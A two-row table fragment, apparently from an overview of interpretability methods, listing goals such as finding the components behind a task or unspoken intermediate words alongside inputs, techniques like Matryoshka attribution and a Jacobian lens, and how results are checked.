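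| Find the components behind a task | paired texts and about 500 training steps | Matryoshka attribution | both benchmark measures |
| Look for unspoken intermediate words | a ready-made Jacobian lens | the lens's word list | swapping one word for another |
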